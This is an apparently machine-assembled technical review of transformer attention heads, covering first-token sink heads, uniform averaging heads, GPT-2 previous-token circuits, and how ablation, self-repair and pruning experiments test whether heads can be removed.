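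To test the idea in a trained model, Barbero and colleagues replaced one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best". The change spread much less through the other tokens' vectors with BOS than without it. However, removing BOS may have disrupted the model as well as increasing mixing. In small models that they trained with BOS always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma reacts similarly, the experiment compares a working model with a badly disrupted one.

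Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Almost no first-token heads formed with 128-token texts, and many more formed with longer texts, although all the models reached a similar loss. This fits the idea that longer texts create more mixing for the model to control.

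The pattern across larger models is harder to interpret. The share of heads with more than 80% of their weight on BOS was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. Barbero and colleagues expected this rise because deeper models mix information across tokens more. But the 405B model also has almost 16 times as many heads as the 8B model, and if those heads are more specialised, a larger share of them would be idle on any given text.

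Mistral is a partial counterexample. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS, nearly all its first-token heads disappeared, yet its loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. The texts had at most 64 tokens, so mixing may not have been much of a problem, and some heads may have attended to another token instead. Still, the result shows that a large model can work without first-token heads on short texts.

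Súkeník and colleagues prove that dense attention doesn't have to make token vectors more alike once the rest of the layer is included, because the value and output matrices can push the vectors apart again. In Llama 3 8B, those matrices did make the vectors less similar, but on average attention increased their similarity by more. Replacing the model's own attention patterns with uniform ones made the vectors much more similar. Across the four models they tested, about half the heads met a condition that guarantees more similarity as attention becomes more even, and few met the opposite condition.

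### Why not attend to the current token?

A diagonal head, which attends only to the current token, also avoids mixing tokens, so the over-mixing argument doesn't explain why heads attend to the first token instead. Súkeník and colleagues give two reasons why attending to the first token is often better.

One explanation is that a diagonal head can't easily output zero. Some heads must add nothing for some tokens and copy an earlier token's vector for others. Assuming that the value of BOS, the first token, is zero, such a head can add nothing by attending only to BOS. Otherwise, it would have to average values that cancel exactly or attend to another token whose value is zero. The values can't cancel if all the token vectors lie on the same side of some plane through the origin, because any weighted average of them also lies on that side. And if the head may later have to copy a token, that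 token's value can't be zero, because the information would be lost.

The head must therefore put all its weight on BOS, the first token, whenever it outputs zero. Conversely, putting all its weight there always gives an output of zero, because the BOS value is assumed to be zero. The proof covers a model that has found the best possible solution to this kind of task, a solution that trained heads only approach. But the main geometric condition seems to hold in practice. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, the BOS vector never had a positive cosine with any other token's vector, so all the others lie on one side.

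The other reason is that training usually penalises large weights, and a first-token head can work with smaller ones. Suppose a text has *n* tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the head needs scores of size κ to make its attention sharp. We can measure the size of its weights by the sum of the singular values of the combined query–key matrix. A head that attends to the first token has to map every query to the same key direction, which requires a sum of κ√*n*. A head that attends to the current token has to match each token with itself separately, which requires κ*n*. With 100 tokens, the sums are 10κ and 100κ.

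Súkeník and colleagues extend this to a copying task with position vectors and include the cost of the feedforward network. The first-token solution needs that network to make updates that a diagonal head could make itself, but its total cost still falls below that of the diagonal solution as texts get longer. When they trained single layers with each pattern on texts of more than 100 tokens, doubling the length raised the cost of the diagonal solution by about 92% and that of the first-token solution by about 6%.

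This comparison may not carry over to models with RoPE. A diagonal head in these models can use the same query and the same key for every token and rely on the rotations to select the distance, so it doesn't have to match each token separately. Súkeník and colleagues leave a full comparison for RoPE to future work. Diagonal heads are also not rare in at least one RoPE model, Gemma 7B, where 9.5% of the heads put at least 40% of their weight on the current token.

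### Whether the first token carries information

The causal mask stops BOS from attending to later tokens, so an unmodified BOS cannot hold information about the rest of the input. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in two vision-language models, which take images as well as text, that the BOS vector is almost the same for every input. It cites work by Yoo, Jang and Chung on audio-visual models, which argues that heavily attended tokens hold global information about the input. That could be true of tokens later in the prompt, which can attend to the tokens before them.

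Zhu and colleagues then let BOS attend to the whole prompt in one layer while the model processed it, so that BOS could carry information about the prompt. They left everything else unchanged. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the BOS vector could then be matched to the correct one of 500 inputs up to 97% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 60.9% on four text benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the best alternative method, although they chose the layer separately for each benchmark.

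Later heads can therefore read information from BOS if it is there. But once BOS carried information, the attention weight on it fell by 2 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and the weight on the prompt rose. This drop would be expected if heads had been attending to BOS because it held no information.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that heavily attended tokens can label other tokens. In one head of Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft language model, two tokens received most of the attention from later tokens. Each added its own vector to the tokens attending to it, which split those tokens into two groups still visible many layers later. Zhang and colleagues also construct a small model that uses such labels to average only the numbers after a separator.

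Their evidence that language models rely on these labels is weaker. They compressed Phi-3 Medium by half with three methods. The compressed model that best preserved the heavily attended tokens also gained the most from worked examples in the prompt. But the methods differ in other ways too, so the labels may not explain the larger gain.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the do-nothing account is right for the first token and that labelling happens at later ones. If so, the two accounts are compatible. They conflict only when they describe the same head on the same text, because a head can't add nothing and also add a label large enough for later layers to use. The do-nothing account also fits the argument about mixing, since a head that adds nothing doesn't mix tokens.

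Even BOS could label tokens to some extent, because its value is constant but the weight on it can vary with the words. If a head gives BOS a weight of 0.95 at some tokens and 0.10 at others, BOS's contribution to the head's output differs by 0.85 times the length of the BOS value. Later layers could easily detect that difference if the length were 1, but at a length of 0.05 the difference is only about 0.04, so the BOS value would hardly work as a label.

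## What uniform and previous-token heads pass on

A head that attends only to BOS adds the same vector to every text. A uniform head's weights are just as predictable, but its output depends on every word so far. Putting a weight of 1/*i* on each visible token in the head formula gives

$$m_i=\frac1i\sum_{j\le i}v_j,\qquad v_j=x_j W_V W_O$$

so the head outputs the running mean of the values. Each new token moves that mean a fraction 1/*i* of the way towards its own value:

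$$m_i=m_{i-1}+\frac{v_i-m_{i-1}}{i}$$

At position 1,000, a new word shifts the mean by only a thousandth of the difference between its value vector and the previous mean. But if 5% of the words in a text are about cooking, they get 5% of the weight in the mean, however long the text is. A uniform head is therefore much better at passing on a text's topic than the identity of a particular word.

The mean also loses word order. In the first layer, a uniform head has the same output at the last word of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". GPT-2's position vectors don't change this, because, leaving aside normalisation, the head averages the same three words and the same three positions in both sentences. A uniform head in a later layer can produce different outputs if an earlier head has recorded some of the order. For example, a previous-token head adds "dog" to the vector at "bites" in one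 sentence and "man" in the other, so the later head averages different values.

### How a mean can show position

If the first token has value *a* and every later token has value *b*, the mean at position *i* is *b* + (*a* − *b*)/*i*. The first token's share of the mean, 1/*i*, falls by 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, from 0.100 to 0.091, but by only 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

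Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, use a uniform head to build a position encoding for a model that has none. Every token has the same key, so the scores are equal whatever the query. The value is 1 for BOS and 0 for every other token, so at position *i* the head writes exactly 1/*i*, which the feedforward network converts to *i*. In later layers, the query at position *i* contains the pair (1, −*i*) and the key at position *j* contains (*j*, 1). Their dot product is *j* − *i*, which depends only on distance and is highest for the most recent tokens.

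The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Converting 1/*i* to *i* also takes a wider network in longer texts. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that a feedforward network with ReLU units, a common type, needs a width at least proportional to the text length to do this accurately enough to tell whole numbers apart.

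In real text, the later tokens have different values, and averaging them leaves other clues to position. One is the size of the mean, since the variance of an average of *i* independent random values falls as 1/*i*. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* that attention in an untrained GPT-style model is almost even, so this signal exists before training starts. In a trained model without position encoding, the lowest layer still had nearly even attention and falling variance, but higher layers didn't. Chi and colleagues averaged attention over all the heads in a layer, so their results don't identify individual uniform heads.

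The direction of the mean changes too. Running means at neighbouring positions have most of their tokens in common, so they point in similar directions. If all the values are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the means at positions *i* and *j*, with *i* the earlier, is

$$\cos(m_i,m_j)=\sqrt{i/j}$$

This gives a similarity of 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, 0.71 for 10 and 20, and 0.32 for 10 and 100. In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) looked for this pattern in small models trained on four tasks, such as reversing a string of digits. After the first layer, the nearer of two earlier tokens had the more similar vector 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 48% to 58% in the raw embeddings. Variance was a less reliable guide to position in the trained models, and in one example its order had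 reversed by the last layer.

Larger language models can also learn position information without an encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 13.10 with no position encoding, against 13.05 with learned position vectors. They also trained a small network to predict a token's position from its residual stream. By the middle layers, its predictions were about as accurate for the model without position encoding as for the one with learned vectors. They became less precise further into the text, as expected if the signal fades with distance from the start.

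The model also used this information. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the earlier tokens, its average loss on the next token rose from about 4 to about 11. A masked language model, which has no causal mask, failed without position encoding. Its perplexity was 147, compared with about 4 for the versions with position encoding. This is good evidence that the causal mask supplies the position signal. The idea that the model counts the tokens before each position is a conjecture, and Haviv and colleagues didn't look for heads that might do this.

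Kazemnejad and colleagues found that attention patterns in their models trained without position encoding were most like those in models with a learned score adjustment for each distance. This suggests the models without position encoding had learned relative distances, but doesn't show how. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that a signal of 1/*i* is weaker than a separate vector for each position. In its experiments, models without position encoding did poorly on a copying task despite an extensive search of training settings.

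### Position through a uniform head in GPT-2

In GPT-2, a uniform head can provide a position signal that doesn't fade, because the values it averages include the position vectors. If some component of those vectors changes linearly with position, as *a* + *bj* at position *j*, its mean over positions 1 through *i* is *a* + *b*(*i* + 1)/2, which changes by *b*/2 at every step.

A study of neurons that respond to repeated words describes a nearly uniform head in the first layer of GPT-2 small, L0H11 (layer 0, head 11, counting both from zero). Most other heads in that layer attend to the last 30 or so tokens, but L0H5 attends roughly evenly to the current word and its earlier copies.

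Neuron 1168, in the same layer's feedforward network, tends to activate when the current word last appeared some way back. Through L0H5, the position vectors contribute an amount to this neuron that falls roughly linearly with position. When the word at position 500 also appears at position 200, L0H5 averages the two contributions, so the result is higher than for position 500 alone. But a new word at position 100 would give an even higher result, so the neuron needs a correction for the current word's position.

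The other heads appear to provide a steady background. L0H11 contributes the running mean of the position vectors, and the combined contribution of all the heads and the current token's own position vector stays near −0.2 after the first 200 tokens. Against this background, copies that are 100 tokens back on average raise the neuron's activation by about 1.0.

These numbers come from multiplying the model's weights together and treating the normalisation as linear. The study didn't switch off L0H11, so the head's share of the correction is unknown. A test that replaced each head's output with its average for the same position would miss this role, because the average would contain the same correction.

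### Counting with averages

A uniform head can also count tokens. If each opening bracket has a value of 1 and every other token, including BOS, has a value of 0, averaging over BOS and the first *i* tokens gives the number of opening brackets divided by *i* + 1. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, show that a model often doesn't need to undo this division. Two counts at the same position have the same denominator, so the model can compare them directly.

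Their example is checking whether brackets balance. A uniform head tracks the shares of opening and closing brackets, and the feedforward network marks every position where closing brackets are ahead. A uniform head in a later layer then counts the marks. The brackets balance if the final shares are equal and there are no marks. In "())(", the totals match, but the network marks the third position. Two layers of averaging can therefore detect misordered brackets that a single average would miss, because the causal mask gives each position a different set of tokens to average.

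A mean can't give a count without a fixed reference. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) notes that without a causal mask or position encoding, attention preserves only the proportions of the tokens, so "10" and "1100" look the same. BOS can provide the reference if its value is distinct from the others. In "10" after BOS, the digit 1 and BOS each have a share of 1/3, while in "1100" their shares are 2/5 and 1/5. Dividing the digit's share by BOS's share gives the counts, 1 and 2.

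A uniform head could in principle tally the whole vocabulary. For the sequence "a a b b a c c d a", the shares are 4/9 for *a*, 2/9 each for *b* and *c*, and 1/9 for *d*. Yehudai and colleagues prove that this works without error if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. If the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the number of dimensions, some texts of length *n* produce errors on the order of √*n*, whatever the embeddings. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, while the small version has only 768 dimensions in the residual stream and 64 in each head's values, so its uniform heads can pass on only an approximate tally.

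The trained models that researchers have examined count more selectively. *Contextual Counting* (2024) trained a small transformer to count the 1s in a marked part of a sequence. The head that did the counting attended only to those 1s and to BOS. If BOS and the marked 1s all had equal scores, the 1s would together get half the weight when there was one of them and two-thirds when there were two. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that several first-layer heads in a language model jointly track the number of characters in the current line. The amount of attention these heads give to the last line break varies with its distance, so their attention isn't uniform.

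### From uniform heads to copied words

In GPT-2 small, uniform heads may perform the first step in a chain that lets the model copy text. Induction heads perform the last step by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and attending to the word after it. If a text contains "ninja turtle" and later "ninja" again, an induction head attends to "turtle". This requires a record at "turtle" that "ninja" came just before, which a previous-token head can supply.

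In the proposed chain, early uniform heads write detailed position information, rough previous-token heads in layers 1 to 3 use it, and L4H11 combines their results into a much cleaner pattern, all before the induction heads. L4H11 gives the previous token about a hundred times as much weight as the distance with the next-highest weight, while L3H3 gives it only about twice as much.

#### Where the position information comes from

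GPT-2's previous-token heads do not seem to work by comparing the position vectors at the input. One experiment averaged those vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions had the same vector. The model's output barely changed, and the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 looked almost the same. When the phrase to copy was "orange apple", the model still predicted "orange" with over 99% confidence. Performance began to break down only with groups of 50 or 100.

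The running mean from a uniform head could distinguish positions that have identical position vectors. Suppose positions 101 to 110 all have the vector *g*. At position 105, *g* makes up 5/105 of the mean position vector, or 0.048. At position 106, it makes up 6/106, or 0.057.

A second experiment left the position vectors intact and instead set the attention weight on the previous token to zero at every fifth position, in all heads of layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern, so L4H11 depends on what earlier heads write. But the change affected the rough previous-token heads as well as the uniform ones, so it doesn't show that the uniform heads matter. L1H4 also looks fairly uniform and could feed L2H2, but neither experiment switched off a uniform head by itself, so the first link in the chain is still a guess.

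#### How the rough heads find the previous token

The same study isolated the position information in later layers by running prompts that repeated one word 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector. At each layer, the resulting vectors barely depended on which word was repeated. Plotted in three dimensions, they form a helix, as GPT-2's original position vectors do, but the two helices have different shapes.

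The attention scores in L2H2 rise towards more recent tokens, much like the score *j* − *i* in the construction by Kazemnejad and colleagues. The head's query produces this rise by pointing along the curve. If neighbouring positions are 0.01 radians apart on a circle, a query pointing straight at one position scores it only 0.00005 above its neighbours. A query pointing along the curve changes the score by 0.01 per position, a difference 200 times as large and much harder for other information in the vectors to obscure.

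L2H2's attention scores rise with position, and the causal mask blocks tokens after the current one. The head also lowers the score of any token that matches the current token, including the current token itself, so the previous token scores highest. When the same word appears twice in a row, the head lowers the scores of both copies and the pattern fails.

L4H11, by contrast, raises the score of the previous token directly, apparently by using information from six rougher heads (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7). To test this, the study averaged the later position information in groups of ten. This badly damaged L2H2's pattern when done just before that head, but had little effect on L4H11's pattern when done just before L4H11. The rough heads therefore need detailed position information, while L4H11 mostly relies on something else in the residual stream. The rough heads are the likely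 source, though the study didn't block them separately.

#### Changing the copied word

In the last experiment, GPT-2 predicted "turtle" with 99% probability because "turtle" had followed "ninja" earlier in the prompt. Changing L4H11's attention so that "pirate" received the record of "ninja" instead, and doubling the head's output, raised the probability of "pirate" to 65% and lowered that of "turtle" to 26%.

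This shows that L4H11 can pass on which word came before, and that later parts of the model use that information to choose the next word. The head's attention pattern hardly depends on the words, but the information it moves does. Without the doubling, the prediction changed little, probably because the rough heads pass on the same information and outweigh L4H11 at its normal strength. The experiment used one prompt and measured only the predicted word, so the role of the induction heads is an inference.

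An inspection of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small supports this account of L4H11. The inspection covered the ten features most strongly tied to each head. These features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a layer's activity into a larger set of features that people can often interpret. All ten for L4H11 fitted a previous-token head, while more than 90% of the model's heads seemed to do more than one job.

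Six of the ten features for L0H8 tracked the subject of the text, including one for cars. A running mean would be good at tracking the subject, but the inspection didn't cover whether L0H8 attends evenly. It was also limited to ten features per head, so it could have missed other functions.

One induction head, L5H1, usually copies only after at least two matching words in a row. When the researchers reduced longer matches to a single word, its copying score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05. A record of just the previous word isn't enough for this head, so the chain through L4H11 can explain only part of how GPT-2 copies text.

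### Evidence from RoPE models

In models with RoPE, a head can attend to the previous token using the rotations directly, so the GPT-2 chain isn't needed. The uniform head built by Kazemnejad and colleagues wouldn't work unchanged in these models, because rotating identical keys by different angles generally makes their scores differ.

Averages could still be useful to these models, because RoPE encodes distance but not absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, looked for traces of absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They predicted each attention score from distance alone, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added the two tokens' positions. In Llama-3.2-3B, adding the positions explained an extra 30% of the variance for the first five tokens, 3% for tokens 13 to 25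 and 0.3% beyond token 200.

A running mean would fade in a similar way, but Ruscio and colleagues didn't test uniform heads. Removing the causal mask cut the overall trace to 9–35% of its original size. Ruscio and colleagues attribute most of the drop to softmax, which, with the mask in place, divides by a sum over more tokens at each new position. But removing the mask also changes what every head averages, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. First-token heads don't seem to be the main source. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the 52 heads that attended most to the first token reduced the trace by 8%, compared with 17% for 52 random heads.

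In at least one RoPE model, only a small part of the total attention goes to the previous token. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on four novels. About 60% of the attention went to sink tokens, and the previous token received 8.1% of the rest, or roughly 3% of the total. This is an average over all heads, so a few heads could still attend almost entirely to the previous token.

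Previous-token heads in the same layer can carry different information even if they look like duplicates. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examined a small RoPE model in which one head put about 60% of its attention weight on the previous token and several others in the same layer also favoured recent tokens. Switching off a single component of the layer's query weights sharply reduced this attention in all of them, so the heads share much of the mechanism that sets their patterns.

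Their values had much less in common. The heads read parts of the residual stream that overlapped about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less. This evidence is weak because it comes from comparing weights, not from removing heads and measuring the effect. But the result makes sense, since each head's value vector has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream and can carry only part of the previous token's vector. All these heads might be able to use one stored pattern, but removing any of them could still lose information that the others don't carry.

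## Testing whether a head can be removed

Two heads can carry different information even if the model's predictions depend on neither. Researchers test whether heads are needed through ablation, which means switching them off in the trained model and measuring how much worse its predictions become. The result depends on what replaces a head's output, how many heads are switched off at once, and whether the same heads are switched off for every text.

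### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on an unrelated text.

These methods can give opposite results for a first-token head if later layers rely on the nearly constant vector it adds. Mean and resample ablation replace this vector with a nearly identical one, so the predictions hardly change. Zero ablation removes it, and the predictions get worse. These results are compatible because the model needs the vector, but a stored constant could supply it.

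A uniform head's output varies with the text, so mean ablation removes information. If the head passes on the topic, mean ablation leaves later layers with an average topic, while resample ablation gives them the topic of a different text, which can do more damage than losing the head.

Papers sometimes use these names differently. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean ablation" to mean giving a head equal attention weights on all visible tokens. This would leave a perfectly uniform head unchanged, so the head would appear removable even if the model depended on it.

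Zero isn't a neutral value either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure the strength of an ablation using pairs of prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a neuron's activation is *a* on the first prompt and *a*′ on the second, replacing it with *v* amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2v-a-a'}{a-a'}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the value from the other prompt. Zero ablation is a dose of 0 if the two activations are 1 and −1, but a dose of −2 if they are 3 and 1, which goes well past the value for the false statement.

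Zero ablation can also interfere with normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its final scores. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, and normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the change in the correct token's score as

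$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Here *S* and *S*′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and Δdirect is the change in the head's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the score. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Losing the head lowers the score by 0.51, but rescaling raises it by 0.30, so the net loss is 0.21. Much of the 0.30 gain doesn't increase the token's lead over a competing token with a score of 12, because rescaling also raises that token's score by 0.24.

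Rushing and Nanda measured whether ablating a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, shrank the residual stream. They used the 2% of tokens where the head added most to the correct token's score. Resample ablation shrank the stream on 91% of these tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though that head had been adding to it.

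### How other components make up for a missing head

The effects measured in single-head tests can be added up only if removing a head has the same effect whether or not the others are present. Kadem and Zheng point out that this often isn't true in transformers. One reason is self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for a missing one.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport someone plays. The researchers replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late feedforward networks, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.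 Removing a middle layer that directly added 1.0 to the answer's score would therefore lower the score by only about 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found the same effect for individual heads in several model families, on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. On average, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat that figure as a rough guide.

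Some of the rest comes from neurons that partly cancel a head's output. For example, a head might add 1.0 to a score and a later neuron might respond by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by only 0.3. The ablation correctly measures the effect of removing this head, but it understates the head's own contribution of 1.0 and can be badly wrong as a guide to the effect of removing several heads together.

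GPT-2 small, for example, should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three heads copy that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changed the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

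It is less clear what the compensating heads do in the intact model. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail, but *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to two heads that normally lower the model's score for the name it is about to predict. When the copying heads are removed, that prediction is weaker, so these two heads suppress it less.

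Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works like this. They disturbed a few neurons that carry a model's true-or-false judgement and measured how much other components then contributed to the right answer. The contribution followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=b+\gamma\lambda$$

If *b* is 1 and γ is −2, the component contributes −1 in the intact model, where λ is 1, and +1 when λ is 0. Removing it would improve the intact model's answer but worsen the answer once the main signal is gone, so a test on the intact model would give the wrong sign for the component's effect without that signal.

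Of the 81 components tested across four models, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The components were selected for their effect on words related to truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed a straight line with a negative slope, which suggests that those seven do not stay idle until something fails. Whether a head becomes active after a failure or merely stops opposing the answer, researchers still have to test heads together before pruning them.

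Testing every combination is impossible, but Gong and colleagues offer a check that needs less computation. They measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, both in the intact model and after removing the chosen set, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the name task, this method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. After removing a set of uniform or first-token heads, a researcher could use the same check to find which other heads the model now depends on.

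Previous-token heads may be an exception to self-repair. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that self-repair did not seem to compensate for removing either these heads or induction heads, perhaps because prediction depends on them in almost every text. However, they measured only direct effects on the next token's score, and previous-token heads work largely through later heads. A model may also contain duplicate heads before any are removed. GPT-2's rougher previous-token heads seem to pass on much of the same information as L4H11, so removing L4H11 might do little damage even if no other head changed its behaviour.

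### Switching off different heads for each text

A head can be idle on one kind of text and essential on another, like the Llama 2 head that mattered for code but not for Wikipedia. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues therefore chose which heads to zero separately for each input. This usually gives a higher count of heads that can be zeroed than permanent removal would. If 12 of a model's 100 heads are idle on each text, but which 12 varies from text to text, there may be no head that is safe to remove permanently.

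They tested six properties that might mark a head as inactive:

| Property | Sign of inactivity |
|---|---|
| Average weight on the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the rows | Low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | Short |
| Average length of the value vectors | Short |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Short |
| Average length of the head's output | Short |

Each property gave two scores, one raw and one divided by the layer average, for 12 in all. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues left out very even attention because it is typical of the important early layers. But an important layer can still contain unimportant heads, so their results don't show whether uniform heads can be removed.

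They tested each score for selecting heads against random selection, zeroing up to about 30% of the heads in 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measuring accuracy on MMLU. The average length of a head's output vector relative to its layer ranked first for eight models and in the top three for 13. The next table gives the share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, averaged over the models. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and WinoGrande tests what a pronoun or blank refers to.

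| Benchmark | Using first-token weight | Using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% |

On MMLU, first-token weight alone therefore missed more than 7% of all heads. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the last column uses whichever of the other 11 scores worked best for each model. Choosing among so many scores would raise the figure even if they were all equally good. But a single score, relative output length, also did better than first-token weight in the three models with reported numbers. It allowed 8.6% of heads to be zeroed on average, against 2.6% for first-token weight.

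The OLMo models account for much of the gap. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the 15% of heads with the most first-token weight on MMLU included some that put as little as 0.077 of their attention on the first token, below the usual thresholds of 0.3 or 0.4 for a first-token head. OLMo heads often put weight on a second token with little meaning, which this score doesn't measure. Without the four OLMo models, the averages are 5.9% for first-token weight and 10.3% for the best other score. In three of the remaining ten models, first-token weight was the best score by a small margin.

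These methods also label some heads "inactive" whose outputs are well above zero. In the same OLMo model, zeroing 15% of heads on MMLU meant removing some with outputs up to 46% as long as the layer's average. A uniform head could fall below that limit just because averaging shortens its output, and the model might still use that shorter output.

Zeroing heads in this way doesn't make the model faster, because it has to compute a head's output before measuring that output's length. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues present the method as a way to understand heads. They didn't test it on text generation, where wrongly zeroing one head could spoil all the text that follows.

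### Removing first-token heads for good

Sok and colleagues removed heads permanently by setting their part of the output projection to zero. They ranked heads by their attention weight on the BOS token while the model answered MMLU questions, then removed the highest-ranked ones, leaving the first and last layers intact. They didn't retrain or rescale the model afterwards.

Before that, they zeroed heads one at a time. Removing a head with a high BOS weight hardly changed MMLU accuracy in any of three models. Removing heads with low BOS weights had more varied effects, especially in Gemma-3-4B, which has about a quarter as many heads as the other two.

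The effect of removing many heads together depends heavily on the metric. In the table, accuracy is averaged over eight multiple-choice benchmarks, perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that the model solves by writing out an answer.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy | Perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 0.648 | 10.21 | 0.392 |
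| | 12.5% | 0.641 | 11.27 | 0.263 |
| | 25% | 0.624 | 16.03 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.673 | 7.71 | 0.491 |
| | 12.5% | 0.669 | 11.25 | 0.445 |
| | 25% | 0.631 | 20.55 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 0.649 | 17.31 | 0.861 |
| | 12.5% | 0.643 | 19.87 | 0.317 |
| | 25% | 0.602 | 34.87 | – |

At 12.5%, multiple-choice accuracy fell by less than a hundredth in every model, but Qwen3-4B lost almost two-thirds of its score on the maths problems. Its score on HumanEval, a code-writing test, also fell from 0.750 to 0.543. Those heads clearly contributed when the model had to write out a solution.

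Guessing would score about 0.34 on these multiple-choice tests, so the useful range of scores is narrower than 0 to 1. At 25%, Llama's score fell from 0.673 to 0.631, a loss of about an eighth of its margin above guessing. On MMLU alone, it fell from 0.653 to 0.524, nearly a third of its margin above guessing on that test. Its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55.

Multiple-choice accuracy can miss this kind of damage because it depends only on which answer ranks highest. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the next most likely answer 0.2. If pruning cuts both to a quarter of their original values, the model still picks the right answer, although that answer has become four times less likely. Written solutions are more sensitive to the damage because mistakes accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of making the solution wrong, only about 37% of 100-token solutions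 will be correct.

Perplexity can also miss damage from pruning. When Sok and colleagues pruned a quarter of Llama using Wanda-SP, a method based on the sizes of the weights and their inputs, perplexity rose only to 10.75, but average accuracy fell further, to 0.572. It makes sense to report perplexity, multiple-choice accuracy and written answers together, since a pruned model can do well on one and fail badly on another.

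### Switching off uniform heads

Of the three groups, only Luo and colleagues tested uniform heads directly. They masked varying numbers of uniform, scattered and local heads in the first two layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured accuracy on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. They don't define masking precisely, but it presumably removes the head's contribution. Masking even one local head seriously reduced accuracy. Masking a few uniform heads made little difference and sometimes improved accuracy. Uniform heads were also safer to mask than scattered heads, as long as the number was small.

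This is some evidence that a few uniform heads can be removed, but 200 questions is a small test. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, although asking the same questions before and after masking reduces the uncertainty. The comparison with other types of head strengthens the evidence by showing that not every head in these early layers can be removed.

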